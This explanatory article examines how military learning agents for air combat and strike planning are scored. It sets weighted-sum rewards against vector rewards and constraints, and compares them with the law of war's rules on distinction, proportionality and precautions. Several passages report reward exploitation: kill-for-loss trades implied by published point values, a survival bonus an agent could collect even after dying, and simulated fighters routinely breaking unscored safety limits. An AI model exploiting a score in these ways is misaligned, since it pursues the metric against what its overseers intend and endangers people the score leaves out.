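# How military learning agents are told to weigh mission success against collateral risk

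## How learning agents are scored and what the law of war requires

Military learning agents are programs that learn to fly, fight or plan by trial and error, mostly in simulators, using a numerical score. They play the enemy in pilot training, take part in wargames, propose plans for air strikes and, in a few test programmes, fly real fighter aircraft. An agent learns only to raise its score. If it gains one point for each target destroyed and loses one for each aircraft lost, it will learn to sacrifice an aircraft whenever doing so destroys more than one target, whether or not anyone intended that. Someone therefore has to decide how to weigh mission success against lost aircraft, disobeyed orders and dead civilians. Designers have expressed that decision as weighted sums, priorities that a user can change, hard limits, ranked rules and casualty values that a commander sets in advance.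 The law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), governs part of the decision, though states wrote it with human commanders in mind.

### The raid on Libya in 1986

Human crews had to weigh mission success against collateral risk long before any program did. On the night of 14 to 15 April 1986, US aircraft bombed five targets in Libya after an attack on a Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers. Endicott's *Raid on Libya* describes in detail the three targets in and around Tripoli, which the Air Force attacked with F-111F bombers flying from England.

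France and Spain refused to let the bombers cross their territory. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *El Dorado Canyon*, the detour made the trip 6,400 miles and 13 hours long, with eight to twelve in-flight refuelings per aircraft. A normal NATO sortie for an F-111 lasted about two hours. Planners limited each aircraft to one pass over its target to protect the crews. To protect civilians, Vice Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the operation, ordered every crew to identify its target on more than one system and to abort if the weapon-guidance or navigation equipment was not fully working.

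Nine bombers set out for the Bab al-Aziziyah barracks, in a crowded part of Tripoli. One flew the wrong way after the last refueling, and one turned back over the sea. Three more reached the target area but aborted with faulty equipment. Another crashed into the sea, killing both crew members. The remaining three dropped their bombs. Two heavily damaged the compound. The third crew misread an aiming point on the radar screen and dropped its one-ton bombs near the French embassy, a mile and a half from the compound.

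Endicott attributes the high abort rate to the severe rules of engagement, the long flight and the fragility of some F-111 systems. The detour around closed airspace put hours of extra strain on the electronics, and under the order protecting civilians, crews with an electronic fault had to leave their targets unbombed.

How successful the raid was depends on what one counts. The U.S. Air Force's *1986*, a short official history, credits four F-111s with successful drops. Seven others missed, and six had mechanical trouble or held their bombs because of the rules of engagement. Yet Endicott finds that only one of the eleven crews that released bombs made an error that caused significant collateral damage. A score for targets hit would rate all seven misses the same, while a score for civilian harm would rate one of them far below the rest. A score for own losses would count only the aircraft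 lost at sea. The six crews that dropped no bombs would gain nothing for targets hit and lose nothing for civilian harm or own losses.

### Where learning agents are in use

Pilot training is the most settled application. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, explain in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* that trainee pilots fly against simulated aircraft that behave predictably, so instructors have to control many of them by hand. Programmers traditionally build these opponents by interviewing experts, turning the interviews into a conceptual model and then into a script, and some knowledge is lost at each step. An agent that learns from experience in the simulator could replace the script. Gorton and colleagues name two other uses: mission planning, where simulation helps staff predict how a plan will turn out,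 and tactics development, where agents explore new strategies with few restrictions. Finding a strategy that no pilot would try is part of the purpose of tactics development, but in a planning aid the same strategy may be a plan that no commander could approve.

One such planning aid is CONCORD, which Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues trained in the wargame simulator Command: Modern Operations (*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, 2026). Given a mission, it plans a whole air strike: when to suppress the air defences, which routes to fly, which weapons and decoys to use, and under what condition to press the attack. It can also recommend standing down.

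Some agents now fly real aircraft. In July 2026 DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced flights of a modified F-16 controlled by an AI agent, with a pilot aboard who can switch between human and AI control. The work follows earlier flights of the X-62A VISTA, a one-of-a-kind test jet in which an agent flew a dogfight. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that agents on the X-62A have since used an infrared sensor to make 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. In Sweden the manufacturer Saab has flown its own agents on the Gripen E, an operational fighter, in combat scenarios beyond visual range. According to Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, these agents accumulated millions of simulated flight hours while software evaluated their actions "against defined objectives", which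 the article does not list.

A badly chosen score in a training simulator produces an unrealistic opponent and wastes a pilot's time. But when engineers load a policy trained in simulation into an aircraft, it keeps the behavior it learned there.

### How an agent learns from a score

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, which might include its position, fuel, weapons and perhaps the radar contacts around it. It then picks an action, such as turning, firing or heading home. The simulator computes what happens next, often with some randomness, and returns a new state and a numerical reward. This repeats until the mission ends. The rule the agent uses to pick actions is called its policy. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable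 parameters, which takes the state as input and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action.

Early in training, the policy acts roughly at random. After each batch of missions, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent must also keep trying actions that look worse, or it would settle on the first acceptable behavior and never find a better one.

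What the algorithm tries to maximise is the expected return, the average over all the ways a mission can unfold of the rewards added up from start to finish:

expected return = average of (r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + ...)

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts a little over a third as much.

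This formula averages rewards, so a policy that ends in disaster in one mission out of fifty can still score highest if the other forty-nine earn high rewards. The formula includes only rewards, so a rule that no reward or penalty reflects has no effect on learning unless the designers impose it some other way.

Rewards are often too rare to learn from. An agent that gets a point only for destroying a target may fly thousands of missions without earning one. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping, which Gorton and colleagues describe. Each added reward helps the agent learn but also slightly changes the goal it is trained toward.

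### One number or several

The reward in that account is a scalar, a single number. If a designer cares about several things, the usual course is to give each a number and add them up. The alternative is a vector reward, which keeps one number for each objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, set out the standard definitions. With a vector reward a policy has a separate expected return for each objective, V₁ for the first, V₂ for the second, up to Vₙ. A weighted sum turns them back into one number:

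V = w₁·V₁ + w₂·V₂ + ... + wₙ·Vₙ

The weights w₁ to wₙ are positive and add up to 1, and each one sets how much its objective counts.

Without weights, it is often impossible to say which of two policies is better, because one does more damage to the target and the other does less to the neighbourhood. Weights are not needed when one policy dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, where improving on one objective means doing worse on another.

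To illustrate what a weighted sum can and cannot do, suppose an agent gets one point for destroying the target and, scored separately, one point if no civilian is harmed. Without discounting, the two expected returns are the probabilities of these outcomes.

| Plan | Target destroyed | No civilian harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at once with a large bomb | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Wait for dark, then use a small bomb | 0.50 | 0.65 |
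| Use the small bomb at once | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Stand down | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Waiting for dark dominates using the small bomb at once, which leaves standing down, waiting for dark and using the large bomb on the Pareto front. Let w be the weight on the target and 1 − w the weight on civilians. Standing down has the highest weighted sum when w is below about 0.36, and the large bomb has the highest when w is above that. At the crossing point, those two plans score 0.64 each and waiting for dark scores 0.60. The agent therefore never chooses to wait for dark at any weight, although a commander might well prefer that plan. Around 0.36, a tiny change in the weight moves the agent from doing nothing to the most destructive option.

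Policies that win under some set of weights form what Hayes and colleagues call the convex hull, which can be smaller than the Pareto front. An agent can get around this gap if it is allowed to choose at random. Dropping the large bomb in five missions out of nine and standing down in the other four destroys the target half the time and spares civilians 72% of the time, which on average beats waiting for dark. But people may not accept such a policy. Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and they distinguish problems where only the long-run average matters from problems where each outcome matters. People living beside a target don't benefit when the agent stands down on a mission elsewhere.

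Two other methods need no weights. A constraint is a limit the agent must respect, separate from the reward it maximises. If the chance of sparing civilians must be at least 0.60, the best remaining plan is to wait for dark. A strict ranking, or lexicographic order, considers a lower objective only when options are equally good on every higher one. If sparing civilians ranks first, the agent stands down, because no other plan is as likely to spare them.

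Hayes and colleagues criticise the way engineers usually arrive at a scalar reward, which is to set some rewards and penalties, train the agent, then adjust the numbers and retrain until its behaviour seems acceptable. The engineer tries only a few weightings and may miss a far better one. Doubling a weight does not double the outcome it stands for. The procedure also leaves a choice that belongs to a government or a commander to an engineer, who has to guess both what the decision-maker wants and how the weights will affect the agent's behaviour. If preferences change later, the agent needs retraining.

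Their complaint about explanation is the most relevant to military use. If a household robot smashes a vase, its owner may ask why it did not swerve. An agent that combines everything into a single value can report only that swerving scored, say, 3.451 lower. An agent with separate values could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then tell whether the agent overestimated the risk to the dog or its designers gave too much weight to a harmless bump.

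A single number can represent what people want well enough when the decision-maker knows the exchange rates between goals beforehand and they stay fixed. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods on an open market, where prices serve as weights. Some researchers argue that a single number can always represent what people want, but neither a market nor the law sets an exchange rate between civilian lives and military gain.

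### What international humanitarian law requires

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Three of its rules bear on almost every attack.

Article 48 of the *Protocol 1 Additional to the Geneva Conventions* (1977) sets out the rule of distinction. Parties to a conflict must always tell civilians apart from combatants, and civilian objects apart from military objectives, and they may direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. In case of doubt, a person, house or school counts as civilian.

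Whether a vehicle is a lawful target can depend on how it is being used at that moment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to strengthen the law of war, gives an example in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. An army temporarily takes over a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front, and the vehicle is a lawful target only while that use lasts. A weapon that recognises trucks by their shape could strike a similar one full of fleeing families.

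Proportionality covers attacks on military targets that will also hurt civilians. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", civilian injury or damage to civilian property, if the total would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that attackers have to judge by what they can reasonably foresee. The bombs near the French embassy therefore do not by themselves prove that the plan was unlawful, and a reckless plan would not be excused because it happened to turn out well. The treaty gives no figure for "excessive". When asked for a standard, specialists in the law of war have given answers ranging from damage that would shock the conscience to damage that is merely unreasonable.

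Precautions, in Article 57, come on top of proportionality. Those who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose means and methods so as to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it;
- refrain from an attack if they expect excessive harm;
- cancel or suspend it if the target turns out to be civilian or specially protected, or the harm excessive;
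- give effective advance warning where civilians may be affected, unless circumstances do not permit.

If several targets would bring a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. The ICRC's report on an expert meeting concludes that incidental civilian harm can be lawful only if the attackers took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. An attack that kills one civilian for a large military gain may still break the law if an equally effective and feasible method would have killed none.

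The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 ratifications of the treaty as of June 2025, but the United States signed without ratifying, and Israel and Turkey have not signed. This matters here because the X-62A is American and most of CONCORD's developers work in Istanbul. In their study of customary law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude that state practice has made proportionality binding beyond the treaty, in both international and non-international conflicts.

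The three rules differ in form. Distinction prohibits attacks on civilians, whatever the military advantage. A weighted sum cannot express this prohibition by itself, because a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty for attacking civilians. Proportionality does weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but separately for each attack and without fixed weights. The duty to minimise harm applies even when the harm is well below excessive. The rule on choosing between similar targets is close to a strict ranking, because civilian safety decides among options of roughly equal military value.

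The legal rules resemble an agent's scoring function only in part. The ICRC holds that the definitions behind the principle of distinction require judgement in context and "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, report a somewhat more permissive consensus among states and the legal experts they gathered in Stockholm. IHL binds people, not machines, but it does not stop commanders from letting autonomous functions inform, support or carry out parts of these judgements. How large those parts may be is still disputed.

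### Own losses, broken orders and civilian harm

"Risk" in the technical literature can mean at least three things, and the Libya raid had all of them.

The crashed F-111 and its two dead crew are the attacker's own losses. A commander has good reason to avoid them, but they are not among the civilian harms that Article 51(5)(b) lists. Always bringing its aircraft home shows that an agent flies well, but doesn't show how it treats civilians.

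Breaching an operational rule is different from violating IHL. Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority on when and how its forces may use force, and they can be stricter than the law, as Kelso's were. No article of the Protocol requires a crew to turn back whenever a navigation system is less than fully functional, so a crew that pressed on could have disobeyed an order without necessarily violating IHL. A crew can also follow its orders and still take part in an unlawful attack. Rules on fuel reserves and closed airspace are operational too. France's refusal had legal force, but it rested on French sovereignty, not on the protection of civilians in war.

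Collateral risk is the chance and extent of incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects. It is the only one of the three that proportionality measures, but experiments often leave it out, partly because many simulators model missiles and radar in detail and hardly model the people on the ground. CONCORD's limits require that crewed aircraft survive, fuel reserves hold and nobody enters closed airspace. Bagci and colleagues report how often a plan breaks one of these limits, but the limits concern own losses and operational rules, so the figure does not measure risk to civilians.

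### An agent that is easy to check may still act unlawfully

Separate objectives might improve on a single hand-tuned score in verifiability, in compliance, or in both. Verifiability is how far an outsider can establish, by inspection, test or proof, that the agent meets a stated requirement. Compliance is whether the agent's behaviour and people's use of it stay within the law.

Separate objectives are easier to verify than a weighted sum. If the requirement is "enter closed airspace in no more than one mission in a hundred", a tester can fly a thousand simulated missions and count how many enter it. The tester can still count entries when the airspace penalty is one of a dozen terms in a weighted sum, but can't tell from the score what limit the designers intended or what the agent gained by breaking it.

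An agent can satisfy every constraint it is tested on and still violate the law of war. For example, a planner might provably never enter closed airspace or run short of fuel, yet bomb a crowded market because nobody included the market in the simulator. Even a separate score for civilian harm is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. An outsider could confirm that the planner keeps expected civilian deaths below ten in every mission and still not know whether ten deaths would be excessive for an attack on a half-empty fuel depot.

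In the reverse case, an agent trained on one opaque score happens to have spared civilians in every trial so far. The ICRC does not accept such a record as sufficient for weapons that select and strike targets without further human intervention. If the user cannot understand, predict or explain what such a weapon will do, the ICRC regards using it as equivalent to firing blind, and therefore as unlawful. On that view, a weapon must be verifiable to some degree to comply with the law, and a state's legal review of a new weapon would have to examine whether it is. The ICRC's position paper does not cover software that only advises a human decision-maker. Officers who approve a plan made with an aid such as CONCORD bear the duties in Article 57, and they need to know which harms the aid's score counted.

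## Hand-tuned rewards in simulated air combat

Most agents that fight in simulated air combat learn from a single reward score that designers build by hand from terms for winning, surviving and flying well. Researchers published the formulas for five such systems in 2025 and 2026. Two of the formulas include numerical values, which readers can use to work out how much risk an agent will learn to accept for a kill.

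### How the scores are built

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, trained two uncrewed fighters to fight two others beyond visual range. Each aircraft carries four missiles. A team wins by destroying both opponents, or by having more aircraft left after 15 minutes. At every step an agent receives

reward = 0.3 × result + 0.4 × advantage + 0.3 × threat

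The result term is zero until the fight ends. It then pays +1000 for a victory, −1000 for a defeat and nothing for a draw. The other two terms are shaping rewards, which the agent receives along the way. The advantage term is

advantage = (1 − θ/π) × exp(−d/D)

where θ is the angle between the agent's direction of flight and the line to the nearest enemy, d is the distance to that enemy, and D is a fixed distance that sets the scale. It approaches 1 when the agent points its nose at an enemy close by. The threat term is zero unless a missile is approaching, and then falls towards −1 as the missile gets closer.

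Position has the largest weight, but the terms have very different scales. A victory brings 0.3 × 1000 = 300 points, while perfect position brings at most 0.4 points per step. Without discounting, an agent would have to hold a perfect position for 750 steps to earn as much as one victory. The result term also ignores a team's losses short of defeat, so a team that destroys both opponents earns the same 300 points whether it has two aircraft left or one.

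*DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people who also worked on the first system, reuses that system's advantage and threat terms. It adds points for each kill, a deduction for each aircraft lost and a penalty for leaving the battle area. Both aircraft in a team receive the combat points, so each is rewarded for its partner's kills. A higher-level policy gives each aircraft a role, such as leader or supporter. In one illustrated fight, the supporter kept flying towards the enemy to draw its fire while the leader attacked from the side. Whether that was a sensible risk depends on the size of the deduction for a lost aircraft relative to the points for a kill, and the paper gives both only as symbols, without values.

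*Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) simulates an unarmed reconnaissance drone that has to cross a ten-kilometre square patrolled by five hostile drones. It earns points for getting closer to its destination and a large bonus for arriving. It loses points for entering an enemy's detection range, leaving the area or staying under attack for too long. Fu and Yang argue that a single policy struggles to balance speed against survival, so they trained three agents with different priorities. One ignores threats, one balances threats against progress, and one is heavily penalised for continued exposure. At each step, every agent estimates how much better each action is than the alternatives, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate from any agent.

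In 50 test runs per method, an ordinary single agent succeeded 64% of the time and came within enemy detection range 1.56 times per mission. The three agents together succeeded 80% of the time and came within range 1.15 times. Adding a module that predicts enemy movements changed these figures to 88% and 0.24. With so few runs, the rise from 80% to 88% could be chance, though the fall in exposure is large. The switching rule also has a weakness, because it compares numbers from three different scores. Doubling all of one agent's rewards would not change how it ranks its actions, but would tend to put it in control more often. The relative scales of the three scores therefore still affect how the system weighs speed against safety.

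*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes an open simulator whose users assemble the score themselves. The available terms cover closing on and tracking the enemy, altitude, speed, missile launches and their outcomes, evading missiles, survival and final victory, among others. Each term has its own weight, and a weight of zero switches it off. The simulator can also report how many points each term contributed, so a developer could see, for example, that an agent earned most of its points from speed and altitude and few from winning. However, the learning algorithm still receives only the weighted total, and the breakdown cannot show what the agent would have done under other weights.

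### What a kill is worth

The most explicit prices come from Switzerland. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked with armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office, on close-range fights in a two-dimensional simulator. A commander policy tells each aircraft whether to flee or which enemy to attack, and separate policies do the flying and shooting. The policy for fighting learns from these points:

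| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Destroying an enemy | +1 to +2 |
| Losing one's own aircraft | −2 |
| Destroying a friendly aircraft | −2 |
| Leaving the battle area | −5 |

Selmonaj and colleagues chose these values so that failures would outweigh kills, and so that an agent that destroys two opponents and then crosses the boundary would end with a loss. Two kills bring at most 4 points and crossing the boundary subtracts 5, so that agent scores −1 at best. The exact value of a kill depends partly on the angle of attack and partly on ammunition. As printed, the ammunition part grows with the share of ammunition already used, so a wasteful kill earns more than an economical one, although they describe this part as encouraging efficiency.

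The points also imply how much risk of losing the aircraft a kill justifies. An attack certain to achieve a kill worth 1.5 points raises the expected score as long as it adds less than a 75% chance of losing the aircraft, because 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The limit is 50% for the least valuable kill and 100% for the most valuable. The same limits apply to the risk of shooting down a friend.

Discounting reduces the penalty for losing the aircraft further when the loss comes later. Selmonaj and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, which shrinks a penalty that comes 20 steps after a kill to 36% of its size. Valued at the moment of the kill, losing the aircraft 20 steps later subtracts about 0.72 points, which is less than the smallest reward for a kill. An agent would therefore score higher by taking the kill and dying 20 steps later than by surviving without it, unless it could expect to earn more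 by living on. The paper doesn't present any of these rates as a decision; they follow from the points and the discount factor together.

The commander policy has different rewards. It gains 1 point for each kill and loses 1 for each friendly aircraft lost, so a one-for-one trade nets zero. It loses 2 points for a boundary breach but none for friendly fire, even though the commander decides which aircraft fight and whom they attack.

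### How designers chose the numbers

Li and colleagues write that they chose their weights "empirically" and kept them fixed in every experiment. Both they and Liu and colleagues removed parts of the learning method one at a time to test which ones matter, but neither group reports a run with different weights. Both systems win most of their fights, but the results don't show whether a heavier penalty for own losses would have led to far fewer wins or only slightly fewer.

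Selmonaj and colleagues also tried other rewards, including a stricter penalty for friendly fire. The standard reward takes points only from the aircraft that shoots down a friend, while the stricter one also takes 2 points from the victim. Over 1,000 test fights, the stricter penalty led to less friendly fire but noticeably more draws, because the agents fought more cautiously. Selmonaj and colleagues kept the milder penalty, arguing that accepting the risk of friendly fire "can still enhance combat performance", though an air force might well prefer more draws to more friendly fire. They counted a fight as a win when all opponents were gone, even if an agent had shot down its own partner.

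In another test, Selmonaj and colleagues added a bonus to the escape policy, which normally receives only penalties. The agent earned 0.1 points for every step it spent more than 13 kilometres from its opponents. Ignoring discounting, twenty such steps offset the penalty for losing the aircraft. Agents trained with the bonus survived for a slightly shorter time than agents trained on penalties alone. When the bonus also required high speed, they flew out of the permitted area more often. Selmonaj and colleagues suggest that an agent could collect enough bonuses to finish with a positive total even after dying.

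Tuning rewards by hand gets harder as rules are added. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a simulated navigation task relevant to video game characters. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. Roy penalized the agent for breaking each rule and tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker rule, all seven agents obeyed it and many also navigated well. With the lava rule added, 2 of the 49 combinations of penalties produced an agent that obeyed both rules and navigated well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that obeyed every rule and navigated well.

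A finer search might have found a combination of weights that works. Some of the weights tried may also have allowed a good policy that the learning algorithm failed to find. An engineer tuning an air combat agent faces both problems and has a slower simulator. BVR Sim offers roughly ten reward terms, and trying seven values for each of ten weights would take about 282 million training runs.

### What the scores leave out

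All five scores count the agent's own losses in some form, even if only through defeat or the danger of an approaching missile. They do little to account for other risks.

| System | Weights or points | Other values tried | Friendly fire | Operational rules | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Printed | None reported | No term | No term | No term |
| Selmonaj and colleagues | Printed, with reasons | Extra terms added or removed | Penalty for the pilot policies, none for the commander | Leaving the area | No term |
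| Sun and Tan | Left to the user | Left to the user | Not among the terms listed | Altitude safety, duplicate missile launches | Not among the terms listed |
| Fu and Yang | Symbols only | Three agents with different emphases | Drone is unarmed | Leaving the area | No term |
| Liu and colleagues | Symbols only | None reported | No term | Leaving the area | No term |

The operational rules in the table differ greatly from rules of engagement. A boundary penalty mainly keeps the agent inside the simulated map. No listed term requires an agent to identify an aircraft before firing, wait for permission or hold fire near an air corridor. In the default setup of BVR Sim, the agent decides only when to shoot, and the simulator's code picks the target from the enemies it is tracking.

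A designer could not fix the last column just by adding a reward term. The agents of Liu and colleagues perceive only four kinds of object: themselves, allies, enemies and missiles. An airliner would have to enter the simulation as one of these, and there are no people on the ground for a falling missile to hit. This simplification is reasonable for research on dogfighting tactics, but it means that the peak win rate Liu and colleagues report, 87%, contains no information about collateral risk.

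### A plan that no weight selects

Suppose a simulator can measure civilian harm and the designer does include it in the score. The agent has three plans for the same mission.

| Plan | Share of the mission achieved | Expected civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 10 |
| B | 0.45 | 4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 |

No plan dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. Let w be the share of the mission that would offset one casualty. Plan A then scores 1 − 10w, plan B scores 0.45 − 4w and plan C scores 0.2.

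B scores higher than A only if 6w is more than 0.55, so w must be above about 0.092. B scores higher than C only if 4w is less than 0.25, so w must be below 0.0625. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the agent never chooses B, just as no weight led to the choice of waiting for dark. The agent chooses A when w is below 0.08 and C when it is above 0.08. At exactly 0.08, A and C tie at 0.2 and B scores 0.13.

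A cap on expected casualties does select B. A limit of five rules out A, and B achieves more of the mission than C.

Choosing at random again does better on average. An agent that picks A in 40% of missions and C in the other 60% averages 0.4 × 10 = 4 casualties, the same as B, and achieves 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 of the mission, which is more than B. Over ten missions, both approaches lead to 40 expected casualties. B causes four in each mission, while the mixture causes 10 in each of the four missions that use A, which exceeds the cap of five. Like the cap, proportionality applies to each attack separately.

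Mathematical work on learning agents often assumes that such mixing is acceptable. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that when policies may act at random, the achievable averages form a convex shape, with no dents. B is then no longer on the Pareto front, because the mixture beats it. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that with two objectives, a mixture of at most two non-random policies is enough to reach the best trade-off for any preference that always favours less cost. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that weighted sums can recover the whole front when it is convex.

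At w = 0.08, every mixture of A and C scores 0.2, as does either plan alone, so the agent scores no higher with the 40/60 mixture than with any other. At any other weight, it always chooses one of the two plans. Anyone who wants the mixture has to specify it separately, and no weight makes the agent choose B for every mission.

### The dispute over a single reward

Designers keep using weighted sums for good practical reasons. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes them as by far the most popular way to combine objectives in problems of this kind. The best-tested learning algorithms are designed to maximise a single number. Selmonaj and colleagues chose one of these, proximal policy optimisation, partly because it is simple to implement and widely known. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues built on its version for teams. When the exchange rates between objectives are known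 and fixed, a case that Hayes and colleagues concede, a designer can train the desired agent directly without using computing time on alternatives.

In their 2021 paper *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a reward could account for all of intelligence, and that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. They saw methods built for several objectives as solutions to special cases that do not usually generalise.

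This approach rests on the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the hypothesis with leading to many of the field's best-known results, but points out that it requires any two outcomes to be comparable and different values to be convertible into a common measure. A single reward signal therefore cannot express the goal of a commander who refuses to say how many destroyed targets a civilian life is worth.

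In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply directly to Silver and his co-authors. They argue that vector rewards are more general than single rewards, because a single reward is a vector with one entry. Methods for vectors therefore also handle single rewards, but the reverse does not hold. They point to trade-offs like plan B, which no weighting favours, and to strict rankings, which in general no single number can represent. In a small problem, a large weight can imitate a ranking. With the three plans above, any w over 0.08 gives the same answer as putting civilians first. This fails when differences in harm can be arbitrarily small, because some gain in the mission will then outweigh them.

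Like Hayes and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues do not want engineers to settle the trade-offs. They add that an agent that scores each objective separately could detect a trade-off unlike any it has met and hand the decision back to a person, whereas an agent that has only a combined score lacks a comparable warning sign.

Part of this criticism applies only to weighted sums, not to every method that gives each plan a single score. The Chebyshev method also gives each plan one score. It measures how far the plan falls short of an ideal on each objective, weights those shortfalls, and keeps only the largest. Here the ideal is a complete mission with no casualties. If ten casualties count as a shortfall of 1, plan A falls short by 0 on the mission and 1 on harm, B by 0.55 and 0.4, and C by 0.8 and 0. With equal weights, the worst shortfalls are 1 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.8 for C, so B ranks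 first because its worst shortfall is the smallest. A designer could also subtract a huge penalty from the score of any plan with more than five expected casualties.

Such formulas give up some of the simplicity that made a single number attractive. Standard algorithms rely on adding up rewards step by step, and Roy notes that nonlinear combinations break this property for a large family of them. Roy's experiments also illustrate how a huge penalty can distract an agent from its task. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, works out when a reward can make a chosen set of acceptable policies score better than all others. In theory, though, a reward with several components can do this for any set of non-random policies, apart from degenerate cases.

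Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared weighted sums with two other methods on a standard problem in which a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasure lies farther away, and each step deducts a point. The version they used has ten best trade-offs between treasure and time, arranged so that weighted sums favour only the extremes. They trained agents with 11 weightings and repeated the experiment ten times. Weighted sums found two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest. The Chebyshev method found three, and Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of non-dominated options throughout training, found nine.

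Hypervolume, a common quality measure, is how much of the space of possible outcomes the solutions dominate. The two extremes alone reached 97% of the best possible hypervolume, so a designer who checked only this figure would hardly have noticed that eight compromises were missing.

Shah and Jeewa's second problem was less favourable to their argument. In Four-Room, an agent collects coloured shapes for three objectives. Training with 64 different weightings yielded only about a dozen distinct solutions, but the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev method. They could not use Pareto Q-learning because it keeps a table of values for every combination of situation and action, and Four-Room has too many combinations. An air combat simulator, with its continuous positions and speeds, has far more. Newer methods replace the table with a neural network, but Shah and Jeewa leave testing them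 to future work.

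## Rules missing from the score: AlphaDogfight, the X-62A and an Air Force thought experiment

Changing the weights in a score cannot make an agent follow a rule that the score leaves out. In 2020 a DARPA competition produced simulated fighter agents that beat experienced pilots. During the fights, both the agents and the pilots kept breaking two safety rules of fighter training, neither of which the simulator scored. Engineers had to add such rules before agents from the same programme could fly a real jet near other people.

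### A dogfight scored by damage

The AlphaDogfight Trials were preparation for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme DARPA began in 2019 to build pilots' trust in combat AI. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the arena that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built for the trials around an open-source F-16 flight model. Eight teams entered agents, which fought one-on-one at close range in a series of events from November 2019 to August 2020. Each agent received exact data on both aircraft, which no real pilot has.

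The simulated aircraft had no guns. An agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone that stretched 3,000 feet ahead of its nose, so it never had to learn when to pull a trigger. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the formula, in which d is the distance between the aircraft in feet:

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500, for d from 500 to 3,000

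An aircraft could do damage only within a set range of distances. Damage built up at 0.8 per second at 1,000 feet, four times as fast as at 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet, known as the hard deck. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. Pope and colleagues list no penalty for a collision.

In training, human pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots at more than 135 degrees from the target's tail. A head-on shot is at 180 degrees. Aviation Week's article *DARPA* reports that the simulation left out the 500-foot bubble and that both aircraft routinely broke the two limits. The damage formula encouraged this because it ignores the direction of the attack, and damage peaks at exactly 500 feet, the edge of the bubble. Two aircraft closing head-on at a combined 1,200 miles per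 hour cover the last 500 feet in less than 0.3 seconds, which leaves almost no time to turn away.

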